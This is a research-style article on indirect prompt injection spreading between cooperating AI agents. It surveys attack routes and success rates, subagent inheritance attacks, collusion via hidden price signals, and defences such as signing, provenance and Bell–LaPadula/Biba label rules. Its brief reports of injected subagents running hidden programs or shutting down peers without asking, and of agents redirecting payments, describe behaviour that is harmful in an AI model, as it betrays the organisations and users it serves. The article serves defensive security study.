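# One-way channels and information-flow rules for AI agents that exchange messages

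## AI agents, injected instructions and security domains

Cross-domain security is the practice of connecting computer systems of unequal trust so that information passes between them only under fixed rules. Governments developed it for classified networks, where a leaked document or a planted file can do serious harm. AI agents now raise a similar problem in ordinary offices. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as calling tools or sending messages, to carry out a task. Agents increasingly work in groups and send each other text, some of which comes from web pages or emails that anybody could have written. The older mechanisms may help here, but that is uncertain because they mostly carry files and fixed-format messages, while agents exchange prose that the receiver may follow as instructions.

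### How agents run and exchange messages

The word "agent" has no settled definition. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, gives a working description of an agent as a system that uses external tools to pursue a goal for a user. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses a shorter description from the programmer Simon Willison, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

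Pirch and colleagues illustrate the agent's loop with a user who wants next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. The runtime, the ordinary software around the model, starts a list of messages containing the standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, anything relevant from the agent's memory, and the user's request. It passes this list to the model. If the model's response includes a request for a tool, here the weather service, the runtime calls that tool and appends the result to the list. The runtime then sends the whole list, including the forecast, back to the model, which produces the next step. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the runtime reaches a step limit.

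The forecast came from someone else's server, but it is now in the same list as the user's request. The model receives both as one stretch of text, called its context. Pirch and colleagues examined four widely used open-source agents and found that all four mixed trusted and untrusted data in a shared context.

When several agents work together, a message from another agent enters the list much as a tool result does. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends that most developers start with a coordinator that plans the work, delegates it to subagents and combines the text they return. In other arrangements, agents publish messages by topic or write their findings to a store that all the others read, so an agent may read text from an agent it never gave a task to.

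A subagent does, in a sense, filter what reaches the coordinator. According to Anthropic's documentation for its agent toolkit, only the subagent's final message goes back, while the files and pages it read stay behind. This keeps the coordinator's context short, but it gives much weaker protection against a planted instruction, because the final message can repeat one. Recent versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scan the final message for text that looks like an instruction before the coordinator reads it. The scan neutralizes imitations of system tags and conversation markers by inserting a backslash, and for some matches it adds a warning line at the top. It never removes or rewords anything, so a polite sentence reporting that a supplier has changed banks would arrive intact.

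### Prompt injection and the confusable deputy

Prompt injection is text placed in material an agent reads so that the agent follows the attacker's instructions. Security researchers distinguish direct injection, where the attacker types into the system, from indirect injection, where the attacker plants the text in a web page, document or email. Indirect injection is the form that matters between agents. As *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) points out, the attacker never has to interact with the model, and the resulting actions use the agent's privileges.

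*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, calls the comparison between the two attacks dangerous. Many security professionals hear "injection" and think of SQL injection, an old attack on websites. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. If a website pastes a visitor's text straight into a query, a visitor who types SQL instead of a surname can make the database run it. Parameterised queries fix this properly. The programmer gives the database a query with blanks in it and supplies the visitor's text separately, as values for the blanks. The database engine can never interpret those values as instructions, whatever they contain.

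A language model's prompt has no blanks reserved for data, as a database query can have. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that tells a model to score a CV against the job requirements and then supplies the CV. One candidate has hidden a line in the document telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. A database treats a command and a surname as different kinds of thing, but a model only predicts the next token, a word or fragment of a word, from all the text so far, including both the recruiter's instructions and the candidate's. Developers can make attacks harder by putting markers around the CV or training the model to give the recruiter's words priority. Neither method creates a boundary that the system enforces, so David C thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection the way programmers fixed SQL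 injection.

That forecast is hedged, but developments since then give little reason to discard it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (September 2026) still describes current models as unable to reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted text, and treats this as an architectural problem that a better system prompt will not fix.

David C instead compares the model to an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that a less privileged party tricks into misusing that authority. The name comes from Norm Hardy's 1988 note *The Confused Deputy*, about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler could write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file for its debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler overwrote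 the billing data because it had permission to write to that file, even though the user didn't.

Tymshare's compiler could be repaired by requiring the user to hand over the permission along with the file name, so that the compiler could write only where the user could. *Silent Egress* (2026) explains why agents are harder to repair. In the traditional case it is unclear whom the deputy is serving, while with an agent that reads the web it is unclear what the user meant. The user asked the agent to fetch the page and has the right to send email, so a check on the user's permissions will allow an email requested only by instructions on the page.

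David C concludes that designers should plan for the model to be confused and limit what it can do when it is, using safeguards that do not depend on a model. He cites a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes a party's text, its privileges should drop to that party's level. If strangers can email the agent, it should have only the powers one would give a stranger while it reads their emails.

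Groups of agents add more deputies to the chain. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic case, in which a compromised agent with few privileges forges a message and an agent with more privileges accepts it and acts. Cyber-security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom work through a hypothetical example in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and other agents come to rely on what it tells them. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, then alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action. In a single line among many recommendations,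 the agencies advise organisations to separate high-risk agents into "distinct domains". They do not elaborate on the phrase, which has a long history in their field.

### Security domains

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Introduction to Cross Domain Solutions* (2018) defines a security domain as a system or collection of systems operating under one consistent security policy. The policy determines how sensitive the information is, who may receive it and how they must handle it. An organisation's OFFICIAL and SECRET networks are therefore separate domains. The SECRET networks of two organisations are also separate domains, because sharing a classification does not put them under the same policy.

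A cross-domain solution is an assured system that controls what information passes between security domains. "Assured" means that testing has given grounds for trusting the system, to a degree that matches the risk. At any connection, the more sensitive or trusted domain is called the high side and the other is called the low side. The solution blocks everything by default and lets through only selected information that conforms to the policy. It may include data diodes, whose hardware lets data travel in only one direction, and guards, which inspect each message at the boundary.

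Complete separation would be safer, and for a long time it was the normal way to protect a secret network. But an analyst on a SECRET network needs public information, and military systems need to send each other messages. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019) presents cross domain solutions as a way to meet these needs, designed to withstand foreign intelligence services as well as common criminals.

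The most relevant security objectives in that guide are confidentiality and integrity. Confidentiality is the assurance that only authorised parties receive information. Integrity, in the Australian wording, is the assurance that nobody modifies information or systems without authorisation. Agents need a slightly broader definition of integrity, because a planted instruction can change what an agent does without altering any stored record. In this broader sense, integrity means that untrusted sources do not influence data or actions that must be trustworthy.

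The Australian Signals Directorate's guide says that malicious content moving from the low side to the high side endangers the high side's integrity, and that data spilling from high to low endangers its confidentiality. The guide also describes a combined attack, in which someone on the low side sends malicious software up so that it will send secrets back down the return path. An injected agent leaks data in much the same way, except that the attacker sends a sentence instead of software.

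### Three agents and two harms

A manufacturer that buys parts from many suppliers might use three agents. A research agent reads the open web for news, prices and new vendors. An analyst agent holds the private supplier records, including contract prices and bank details, and compares them with what the research agent reports. A payment agent can send money and email. The research agent is on the low side. The other two belong on the high side, the analyst agent because its records should stay private and the payment agent because strangers should not be able to influence what it sends.

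The company has two harms to prevent.

- **Supplier records leak out.** A web page advises that any useful market comparison should list the buyer's current contract prices and go to a certain address. The research agent includes the advice in its summary, the analyst agent adds the prices, and the payment agent sends the email. There is a shorter route as well. The analyst agent asks the research agent to find a vendor who can beat a particular price, and the research agent types that confidential price into a search engine.
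- **Web text causes a payment.** The text may bring about a payment that nobody at the company wanted. It may also redirect a real one, if a page announces that a known supplier has a new bank account and the notice travels down the chain until the payment agent settles a genuine invoice to the wrong place. The page in the second case need not contain anything that looks like a command.

Sensible advice for single agents does not fully protect this company. The Frontier Model Forum repeats a warning about the "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and a means of communicating with the outside. It notes a proposal to forbid any one agent from having all three. The manufacturer could follow that rule by giving web pages to one agent, records to another and email to a third, but the messages between them would combine all three again. Any rule that protects the company has to govern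 what information passes between agents, as well as what each agent may access.

### Measuring attacks with AgentDojo

Much of the evidence about defences comes from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that tests agents on untrusted data. It simulates an office workspace, a team chat, a travel agency and a bank, and its first version had 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill that the agent finds in a file. Each setting also has attacker goals, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account, which the benchmark plants as instructions in material the agent will read. The benchmark pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting, so the bank's 16 tasks and 9 goals give 144 cases, and the four settings together give 629. By mid-2026 the number of combinations had passed 900, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection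 Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). Ordinary code checks the outcome, such as whether the money moved. The attack success rate is the share of cases in which the attacker's goal is achieved. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody is attacking, and utility under attack is the share of attacked cases in which it completes the user's task with no harmful side effects. These measures need to be read together because an agent that refuses to do anything has an attack success rate of zero but also no utility.

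A low attack success rate can mislead, because the benchmark's standard attacks are fixed strings. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaced them with adaptive attacks, which are designed and refined against the defence under test. A second language model reviews which earlier injections worked, guesses the type of defence and writes a new injection. Its only feedback is whether each attempt succeeded. PIGuard, a classifier trained to spot injections, had stopped every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but 28 per cent of the adaptive attacks got through. GPT-4o-mini is an old and small model, so the 28 per cent figure is little evidence about current agents, but the jump from zero is a good reason to check what kind of attacker was used for any reported rate. Of five defences that had kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero on that model, only Progent, which restricts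 the tool calls an agent may make, also held against the adaptive ones.

AgentDojo's results are also limited because they come from a single agent reading tool results, with no other agents to pass messages on. Two findings still apply to the payment agent. Debenedetti and colleagues found that in 17 per cent of the original cases, the tools required for the user's task are also enough to carry out the attack, so removing unneeded tools does not help. An agent that has to pay bills is constantly in this position. Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeed far more often when the user names no action and tells the agent to do whatever the content calls for. A coordinator gives the payment agent this kind of task when it tells the agent to act on the analyst agent's latest message.

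## How injected instructions spread between agents, and why authentication does not stop them

The manufacturer's payment agent never opens a web page, but an instruction planted on one can still reach it because the agents in between pass text along as part of their ordinary work.

### From a web page to a payment

For example, the research agent reads the false notice of a supplier's new bank account and writes its usual summary for the analyst agent, reporting that the supplier's prices are stable, its delivery times are longer and its bank details have changed. The summary is in the research agent's own words and doesn't separate what the company knows about the supplier from what a stranger wrote on a page.

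The analyst agent receives this as a message from a fellow agent. It updates the supplier's record and asks the payment agent to pay an open invoice. The payment agent then receives a routine request from its usual sender, with an account number that matches the company's records.

Every step is within the rules for the agent that takes it. In *SoK*, a review of 197 works on multi-agent security, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe the same pattern in a published attack, where outside content passed through trusted agents to one that could run code or send email. They point out that each step can look valid on its own, and that the violation becomes clear only when someone traces origin and authority across the whole run.

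Restating the injected text helps the attacker because it removes the original wording, leaving a message filter less to recognise. It also hides the original source, so the receiver trusts the text as much as it trusts the sender.

The false notice spreads if agents simply believe it and repeat it, but other attacks are designed to copy themselves. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) demonstrated this early on with an injected prompt that replicates from agent to agent, much like a computer virus. Self-replicating prompts outperformed ordinary injections in most of the paper's scenarios.

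### Fourteen attack routes on a six-agent system

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, measured how often several kinds of attack succeed in a group of agents. They built a system for analysing financial documents, with a coordinator and five specialists for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. Their attacker controls some of the content the agents process but none of the agents. For each of 14 routes, they prepared 50 attack texts and counted a success when the target agent acted outside its permitted scope. The agents' standing instructions already told them to reject unauthorised requests.

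They ran every attack on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B and reported the highest of the three rates. The last column of the table gives the rate with all four of their defences in place.

| Where the attack enters | Routes and success rates | Whole group | With all four defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| User input | Overriding the coordinator's instructions 22%; posing as the system 18%; redefining the task 16% | 19% | 3.8% |
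| Tool outputs | Poisoned documents 48%; responses from outside services 44%; tool descriptions 42%; altered output formats 38% | 43% | 4.6% |
| Messages between agents | Instructions in an agent's output 36%; imitation of system messages 34%; long messages that crowd out the receiver's instructions 28%; requests outside the planned chain of delegation 26% | 31% | 1.2% |
| The coordinator's own decisions | Sending tasks to the wrong agent 32%; corrupting the combined result 28%; preventing a workflow from stopping 24% | 28% | 3.4% |

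Tool outputs were the weakest point, as they are for single agents. Messages between agents were the second weakest, and they do not pass through defences at the edge of the system.

Paul and Nandy first tested each defence alone. Signing every message and attaching a record of its origin and the agents that contributed to it cut the success rate of attacks between agents from 31 to 2.8 per cent, but left the rate for attacks through tool outputs at 43 per cent. Filtering everything that entered or left an agent reduced the tool-output rate to 9.5 per cent. Limiting each agent to the tools for its role, and enforcing that limit outside the model, stopped every observed attempt to use a forbidden tool. Tool-output attacks overall still succeeded 34 per cent of the time, because an agent can do harm with the tools it is allowed to use. A monitor that compared message traffic with the expected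 pattern cut the success rate of attacks on the coordinator from 28 to 4.5 per cent.

Paul and Nandy report that overall success fell from 31.2 to 4.2 per cent with all four in place. Their figures for the four groups average only about 3.2 per cent, and they do not explain the difference.

The 2.8 per cent figure for signing needs more careful interpretation than the total. Paul and Nandy explain that injected instructions cannot forge a valid signature, which is true when an outsider slips a message into the channel. But on the most successful message route, an agent that has read poisoned text writes the instructions into its own output, and the system would sign that output with the agent's genuine key. Any protection there has to come from the record of origin, and the experiment tested the record and the signature only together. The filter result is also odd, because attacks between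 agents succeeded exactly as often as before even though the filter was at every agent's boundary.

All three models date from 2024, and the attack texts were not adapted to the defences, so the rates are a poor guide to how current agents would perform. The rates also cannot be compared with AgentDojo's. Yang and colleagues found that studies use "attack success rate" for different events, and here it means any act outside an agent's scope, even if the attack never reached a privileged tool.

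### What spawned subagents inherit

A planted instruction can also spread without any agent writing it into a message. Many frameworks let a running agent create subagents, which need some context to start. In *When Child Inherits*, Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026) examined what context subagents receive, mainly in OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal agent. When OpenClaw created a subagent for a continuing conversation, the subagent got the parent's full context, including the chat history and tool settings, however narrow its task.

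In a harmless demonstration, the researchers told the main agent to read out a certain file whenever a message contained the word "popcorn". They then had it create a subagent whose only job was to tell jokes about history. Nobody told the subagent about the file, but it read the file out when a message to it contained the word. An attacker's instruction in the main agent's context would pass to subagents in the same way, and from them to any subagents they created.

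Subagents also received far more authority than they needed. By default, OpenClaw gave them every tool except those for managing sessions, so the joke-teller could have run commands on the computer. In another demonstration, a subagent created for an unrelated purpose ran a hidden program and set it to start at every login. A third subagent followed an instruction to shut down another subagent created by the same parent, without asking the parent. A compromised subagent could likewise shut down one that was carrying out safety checks.

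Copying also makes cleanup harder. If an operator finds a planted instruction and deletes it from the parent, existing subagents keep their copies. Cai and colleagues derive this from their formal model of agent creation. In practice, they showed a related failure, in which the main agent recorded a file as safe while a subagent was changing it. Yang and colleagues found that, across the wider literature, researchers test recovery less directly than prevention and containment.

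Cai and colleagues repeated the attacks with models from five other vendors, including GPT-5.2-Codex and DeepSeek-V3.2, and all five were susceptible. This supports their view that the fault lies in the framework rather than in a particular model. But they report working demonstrations and no success rates, so the study shows that these failures can happen but not how often. Two other frameworks, Hermes and Agent Zero, start each subagent from a prompt written for its role, so they pass on less. Cai and colleagues attribute the difference to those frameworks having fewer features, so it could disappear if later versions add more.

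### Which text agents obey most

Whether a receiving agent acts on a planted instruction depends partly on where the instruction appears. *Where You Inject Matters* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by keeping the wording fixed and changing its location. The study used 30 long tasks in coding, office work and general tool use, with 36 places to put the text, and counted only the cases in which the agent had read it.

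An agent running GPT-5.4 followed instructions in a project's README or TODO file 2.6 times as often as it followed the same instructions in a code or data file. Programmers use README and TODO files to explain a project and list remaining work, so instructions are normal there. When the planted text asked for an inventory of every file, the agent complied 86 per cent of the time if the text was in the README, 61 per cent in the TODO file, 30 per cent in a data file and 19 per cent in a code file. Guo and colleagues call this the trust region effect, but they use the name to describe behaviour and do not claim to have found anything like trust inside the model.

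For comparison, Guo and colleagues also put the injected text at the end of the user's prompt and in the description of a tool. On four of the seven harmful coding tasks, GPT-5.4 then complied at least 97 per cent of the time. High compliance with the user's prompt is expected, since an agent should generally do what its user asks, but it becomes dangerous when another agent writes the prompt. A coordinator's brief typically reaches a subagent as its prompt, so an injected instruction that survives into the brief would be in the position where compliance is highest. This is an inference, because the study did not test messages between agents as a separate category. Its nearest case is Slack, a team chat application. In 1,440 runs of one office task, GPT-5.4 followed 6.9 per cent of the injections in Slack messages and 1.4 per cent of those in Jira, where teams track tickets.

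Three newer models, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, followed the fixed text in at most 2.6 per cent of cases in any of the three settings, while Gemini 3.1 Pro followed it in 67 per cent of the coding cases. The low rates are encouraging, but they come from tests of a single wording. Guo and colleagues also trained a model to write injections against GPT-4o, then tested it on GPT-5.4. Its injections succeeded in a third of 30 new cases, while three standard attack templates failed in all of them. Guo and colleagues do not report testing the trained model on the models with the low rates.

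### Agents owned by different organisations

In the example so far, one company owns all the agents. But the manufacturer's analyst agent might also negotiate with a supplier's agent, which the manufacturer cannot inspect or reconfigure. In *Seven Security Challenges in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2025) describe what they expect to go wrong in such arrangements. They ran no experiments, and by their count earlier research partly supports two of the seven challenges and none of the other five.

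| Challenge | Hypothetical example | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Unvetted groups | A team formed for one task admits an agent with a hidden backdoor | Argument |
| Collusion | Two firms' agents signal to each other by writing a price as 12.450 instead of 12.45 | Partly measured: experiments on secret messages between agents, but not where nobody can observe the whole system |
| Conflicting goals | A drug company's agent poses as a medical director to steer a hospital's agent towards costly drugs | Argument |
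| Shared self-tuning | One firm's poisoned training data weakens another firm's content moderation | Argument |
| Lost provenance | A trading agent acts on an altered forecast, and separate logs hide where the alteration happened | Argument |
| Split context | Two agents each give an acceptable answer, and together the answers reveal a secret | Argument, with some support from other work |
| Confidentiality against integrity | Agents process encrypted medical data, so none of them can vouch for the prescription the patient later presents | Partly measured: research on private multi-agent services, but not across a chain of organisations |

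Their salary example shows split context most clearly. An outside contractor asks a company's payroll agent for the highest salary in the AI research department, then asks its human resources agent who the highest-paid person there is. Neither answer breaks the rule against revealing individual salaries, but together they reveal one person's salary. Yang and colleagues cite separate research showing that harmless-looking views can combine in this way, so this challenge has more support than Ko and colleagues' table suggests.

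Injection is most directly related to the loss of provenance, the record of where information came from and what happened to it on the way. Once a model has read text from several sources, its output doesn't show which source contributed what. Within one company, an investigator could search the logs and find the page that the research agent read. But if the false bank notice entered through the supplier's agent, the log would belong to the supplier, which might have no duty to share it.

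These arguments are plausible, but researchers have barely begun to test them. Yang and colleagues audited 44 security evaluations of multi-agent systems. In 42 of them, the group of agents was fixed before the run began. In the other two, new agents could be created only to a limited extent and under one administrator. None of the 44 included separately controlled agents that join and leave, which are the central feature of Ko and colleagues' scenarios.

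### What signatures, registries and mutual TLS prove

Several of these problems look like failures to establish identity, which network security has good tools for. In TLS, the protocol that protects connections to websites, normally only the website proves its identity, by presenting a certificate. In mutual TLS both ends present one, so two agents' services can confirm each other's identity, and their messages are protected in transit. A digital signature attaches proof of identity to the message itself. The sender's software computes the signature with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this text, even after the message has passed through relays and logs. A registry lists which keys belong to which agents, and may also list the agents' roles.

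These tools would stop the drug company's agent from posing as a medical director, and they would expose a message altered on its way. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, says that malicious instructions pass easily as legitimate tasks between agents because cryptographic authentication is lacking. This explains forged messages but not the manufacturer's false bank notice, because each message there came from the agent named as its sender. As Ghosh (2026) points out in *PCM*, a lying agent can sign its lie with its own key.

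Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Safe*, measured what signing achieves and what it misses. In their system, one agent reads a user's request and extracts a list of requirements. Ordinary code signs the list, other agents work from it, and code checks their final decision against it. When an attacker altered the list in transit in tests with the small model Qwen3-8B, 79 per cent of the unsigned version's decisions broke a requirement, compared with none of the signed version's.

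They then moved the attack to before the signature, by adding one adversarial line that corrupted the extraction. Bad decisions under signed lists rose from 15 to 38 per cent with Qwen3-8B, from 11 to 64 per cent with gpt-oss-20b and from 17 to 97 per cent with gemma-4-12b. In every bad decision under this attack, the list was already wrong when the code signed it. These are small models on artificial tasks, and a stronger model might well resist that line more often, but the signature would still cover whatever text the agent produced.

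Chen and colleagues also tested checks on the list before signing. The checks blocked all the injected cases but also refused between 11 and 46 per cent of honest requests, depending on the model. They used word lists drawn from the attacks themselves, which made those attacks easier to block.

Ghosh proposes that messages carry evidence. An agent's tool calls go through a separate service that records them in a log the agent cannot alter. When the agent claims that "the tests passed" or that a person approved a refund, it attaches the relevant records. The receiver checks them and treats any claim that rests only on the agent's word as unproven. Ghosh tested this on 712 false claims of 16 kinds. Plain Agent2Agent (A2A), Google's protocol for messages between agents, accepted all 712 because it provides nothing to check them against. His models of six deployed protocols, some of which use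 signatures, accepted between 504 and 712. The new protocol accepted 10, all about real events that later events had invalidated, such as a test that passed before the code changed.

Ghosh designed both the protocol and the benchmark, so the gap may overstate the protocol's advantage. However well the protocol scored, the log in the manufacturer's case could prove only that the research agent fetched a notice from a particular site, not that the supplier had changed banks. Still, if the sender has to attach the record, the payment agent would learn that the account number came from the web, which a signature does not show.

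*Protecting Context and Prompts* (2026) describes a different design, in which an agent that derives a new prompt from an earlier one signs it together with a reference to the earlier prompt and the policy in force. If the user's original request came with a ban on reading passwords, the ban applies to every later prompt in the chain, even when a misled model asks for a password. The reference identifies only the earlier prompt, not the web page that influenced the agent, so the scheme can limit what a misled agent obtains without identifying what misled it.

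### What six national agencies advise

In their May 2026 guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic identity and using mutual TLS for every call between agents. They also advise organisations to keep a registry of trusted agents, compare it regularly with the agents actually running, and refuse any agent or key not on it. They recommend signing authorised commands and checking that messages are intact and fresh, so that an attacker cannot alter a message or replay an old one.

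Nearly all of this establishes who sent a message. The agencies recommend mutual TLS "to ensure non-repudiation", meaning that a sender cannot later deny having sent something, but mutual TLS does not ensure this. It identifies the two ends of a connection while it is open, but leaves no signed message that an outsider could check afterwards. The signed commands that the agencies recommend elsewhere would leave such a record.

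Other recommendations from the agencies deal more directly with what messages contain. The agencies advise separating agents by function, with strict controls where one hands work to another, and keeping a unified log of all exchanges between agents. They also recommend filtering inputs for injected instructions, checking authorisation centrally for each request, and having agents show where the key parts of a response came from. The last of these would help the manufacturer most, because showing that the new account number came from a web page would give the payment agent a reason to stop.

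The guidance does not explain how such a reference should be passed through several agents, who should verify it or what the receiver should do with it. The agencies advise that agents "should consider the trust level of data sources when making decisions", which leaves the decision with the model that the attacker is trying to mislead. Their broader advice is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out the manufacturer's payment agent.

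## Formal rules for who may read from and write to whom

In the 1970s, researchers working for the US military assumed that any program might contain hidden hostile code, so they looked for protection rules that would hold whatever the program did.

The formal rules compare labels. A label is a mark on data that records its confidentiality, its integrity or both, and programs and agents can have labels too. Ordinary code can compare two labels without interpreting any text, so an injected instruction cannot change the result. The original rules concern programs and files, but they extend to messages, because a sender in effect writes to a file that the receiver then reads.

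### Bell–LaPadula: no read up, no write down

*Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973) reports the first results of an attempt to define mathematically what it means for a computer to keep secrets. Its model divides a system into subjects, which act, and objects, which hold information. In a system of AI agents, an agent is a subject and a supplier record is an object. Each subject and object has a level, which consists of a classification, such as SECRET, and a set of categories, such as procurement or personnel. One level dominates another if its classification is at least as high and its categories include all of the other's.

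The finished model has two main rules. Under "no read up", a subject may read an object only if the subject's level dominates the object's. Under "no write down", a subject may write to an object only if the object's level dominates the subject's.

The reading rule follows the way offices handle secret papers, but the writing rule is specific to computers. Cristiá and Rossi (2020), in *Automated Proof of Bell-LaPadula Security Properties*, explain that an operating system decides which files a program may open but cannot control what the program does with their contents. A program with a secret file open for reading and a public file open for writing could copy the secret contents into the public file. The model therefore forbids having both files open this way at once, whatever the program is designed to do.

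The rule suits language models well because it works without anyone tracing which part of a model's input shaped its output. Once the analyst agent has access to contract prices, the rule stops it from sending anything to the research agent, even a question that contains no prices.

*History-sensitive versus future-sensitive approaches to security in distributed systems* (Hernandez and Nielson, 2010) describes ways to make this less severe. In one version, a user may log in below their full clearance and write at that lower level until they log out. The manufacturer could likewise run a separate analyst session that cannot open the supplier records, and let that session question the research agent. Hernandez and Nielson also add a label that starts low and rises to cover whatever the subject has read so far, so an agent can write to public places until it opens something private.

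They added it because the original model relies on a central controller, normally the operating system, that tracks every access. Separate machines have no such controller, and once one machine has received data, the others cannot restrict how that machine uses it. The manufacturer's own runtime could act as controller for its three agents but not for a supplier's agent, so the company would have to treat anything it sends to the supplier's agent as released.

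Bell and LaPadula proved that each of the model's ten operations, such as opening a file or changing a permission, preserves both rules. Cristiá and Rossi later generated the proofs automatically for a modern version of the model. These proofs cover only the model's operations, and a real runtime may have other ways to pass information.

### Biba: no read down, no write up

Kenneth Biba, also at MITRE, reversed the two rules in 1977 to protect integrity. In his strict policy, a subject may read only objects of equal or higher integrity and write only to objects of equal or lower integrity. A further rule lets a subject invoke only subjects of equal or lower integrity. Giving an agent a task is a kind of invocation, so an untrusted agent could not assign tasks to a trusted payment agent.

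Biba proved that if information can pass from one object to another through any chain of subjects, the last object's integrity is no higher than the first's. This holds because each reader is at most as trusted as what it reads, and each object is at most as trusted as whoever writes to it. Under Biba's rules, the manufacturer's agents could not raise the integrity of the false bank notice by restating it.

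Biba also described a low-water-mark policy, which lets a subject read anything but lowers its integrity to match. If il(s) is the integrity level of the subject and il(o) that of the object, the subject's new level after reading is

il′(s) = min(il(s), il(o)).

This is much the same idea as David C's rule of thumb about lowering a model's privileges while it reads a stranger's text.

Biba did not much like this policy in practice, because a program could read one low-integrity file and lose the right to write to the files it needed to finish its work. The only remedy was to restart the program. An agent is easy to restart with an empty context, but the new agent must not read the old one's notes, or its integrity level will drop immediately. Files and saved memories therefore need labels too.

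Under the looser ring policy, a subject could read anything without lowering its own integrity level, and its level limited only what it could write to. Each program then had to check whether what it read was sound. Many agents now work roughly this way, with a language model doing the checking. Biba also sketched an audit version that blocks nothing but records, for each object, the lowest integrity level of anything that could have influenced it. A company that doesn't want payments blocked could use that record to flag an account number that may have come from a web page.

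Purdue University's lecture slides *Integrity* point out that integrity differs from confidentiality because a program can introduce bad data without having read any, but cannot leak a secret it has never read. A language model that has read only trusted records may still get a digit of an account number wrong. Biba's rules would treat the result as trusted, because they limit who can influence the number and do not check whether it is correct.

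### Denning's lattice of labels

In 1976 Dorothy Denning, in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, gave a general form for rules of this kind. Data may flow from a to b only if

label(a) ⊑ label(b),

where ⊑ means "may flow to". Anything computed from both a and b gets the label label(a) ⊔ label(b), called the join, which is the lowest label that both a's and b's labels may flow to.

Denning derived most of this structure from the need for consistency. Data must be able to stay where it is, so every label may flow to itself. If A may flow to B and B may flow to C, then A must be allowed to flow to C, because otherwise a program could do in two steps what the rule forbids in one. If two labels may flow to each other, they are redundant and the system needs only one of them. If the set of labels is also finite, with a lowest label and a join for every pair, it forms a lattice.

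A sequence of operations is therefore secure if each operation in it is secure. So if the runtime keeps correct labels on everything the agents pass along, checking each message separately is enough to catch a forbidden flow, even in the attacks Yang and colleagues describe, where each step can look valid on its own.

A single label can cover confidentiality and integrity together. With two levels of each, data can be public or private, and trusted or untrusted. Flow is allowed if confidentiality does not fall and integrity does not rise:

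(c₁, i₁) ⊑ (c₂, i₂) if and only if c₁ ≤ c₂ and i₁ ≥ i₂.

Public, trusted data may therefore go anywhere, while private, untrusted data may go only to places with the same label. If the analyst agent combines a web report, which is public and untrusted, with supplier records, which are private and trusted, the result is private and untrusted, so it must not reach strangers or cause a payment.

Labels also have to carry over from data to the decisions based on it. In Denning's example, "if a = 0 then b := 0", if b was not zero to begin with, anyone who looks at b afterwards learns whether a was zero, even if the assignment never ran. Denning calls this an implicit flow. Similarly, an analyst agent might cancel an order because a web page reported that the supplier was failing. The page caused the cancellation even if the cancellation repeats none of its words. Denning's model covers flows like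 these but leaves out covert channels, such as a program signalling to another by slowing the system down.

### The manufacturer's three agents under each rule

Suppose the research agent and the open web are public and untrusted, while the analyst agent, the payment agent and the supplier records are private and trusted. Messages between the three agents can go in six directions, and the table shows which of these each rule permits when all the agents are at their starting levels.

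| Message | Example | Bell–LaPadula | Strict Biba | Low-water-mark Biba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research to analyst | Market report | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed, but the analyst becomes untrusted |
| Research to payment | Notice of a new bank account | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed, but the payment agent becomes untrusted |
| Analyst to research | Request for a vendor who can beat a contract price | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
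| Analyst to payment | Order to pay an invoice | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Payment to analyst | Confirmation of payment | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Payment to research | Request for a supplier's email address | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |

The research agent can exchange data with the web under all three rules, since the agent and the web have the same label. Bell–LaPadula stops the confidential price from reaching a search engine but lets the false bank notice through. Strict Biba blocks the notice but lets the price out. With both in force, only the analyst and payment agents may exchange messages with each other, and neither may read anything the research agent finds. This would protect the analyst from web text but also prevent it from doing the comparison it was built for.

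The low-water-mark policy lets the analyst agent open the market report, but the agent's integrity then falls to untrusted. It can no longer write to the trusted queue from which the payment agent takes its orders, or edit the supplier records, so the false account number stays out of them. If the analyst left an order in an untrusted file, the payment agent could read the file, but its integrity would also fall and it could no longer make payments from the company's account. The company's money is safe, but anyone who gets the analyst to read a web page can stop it from ordering payments until somebody restarts it.

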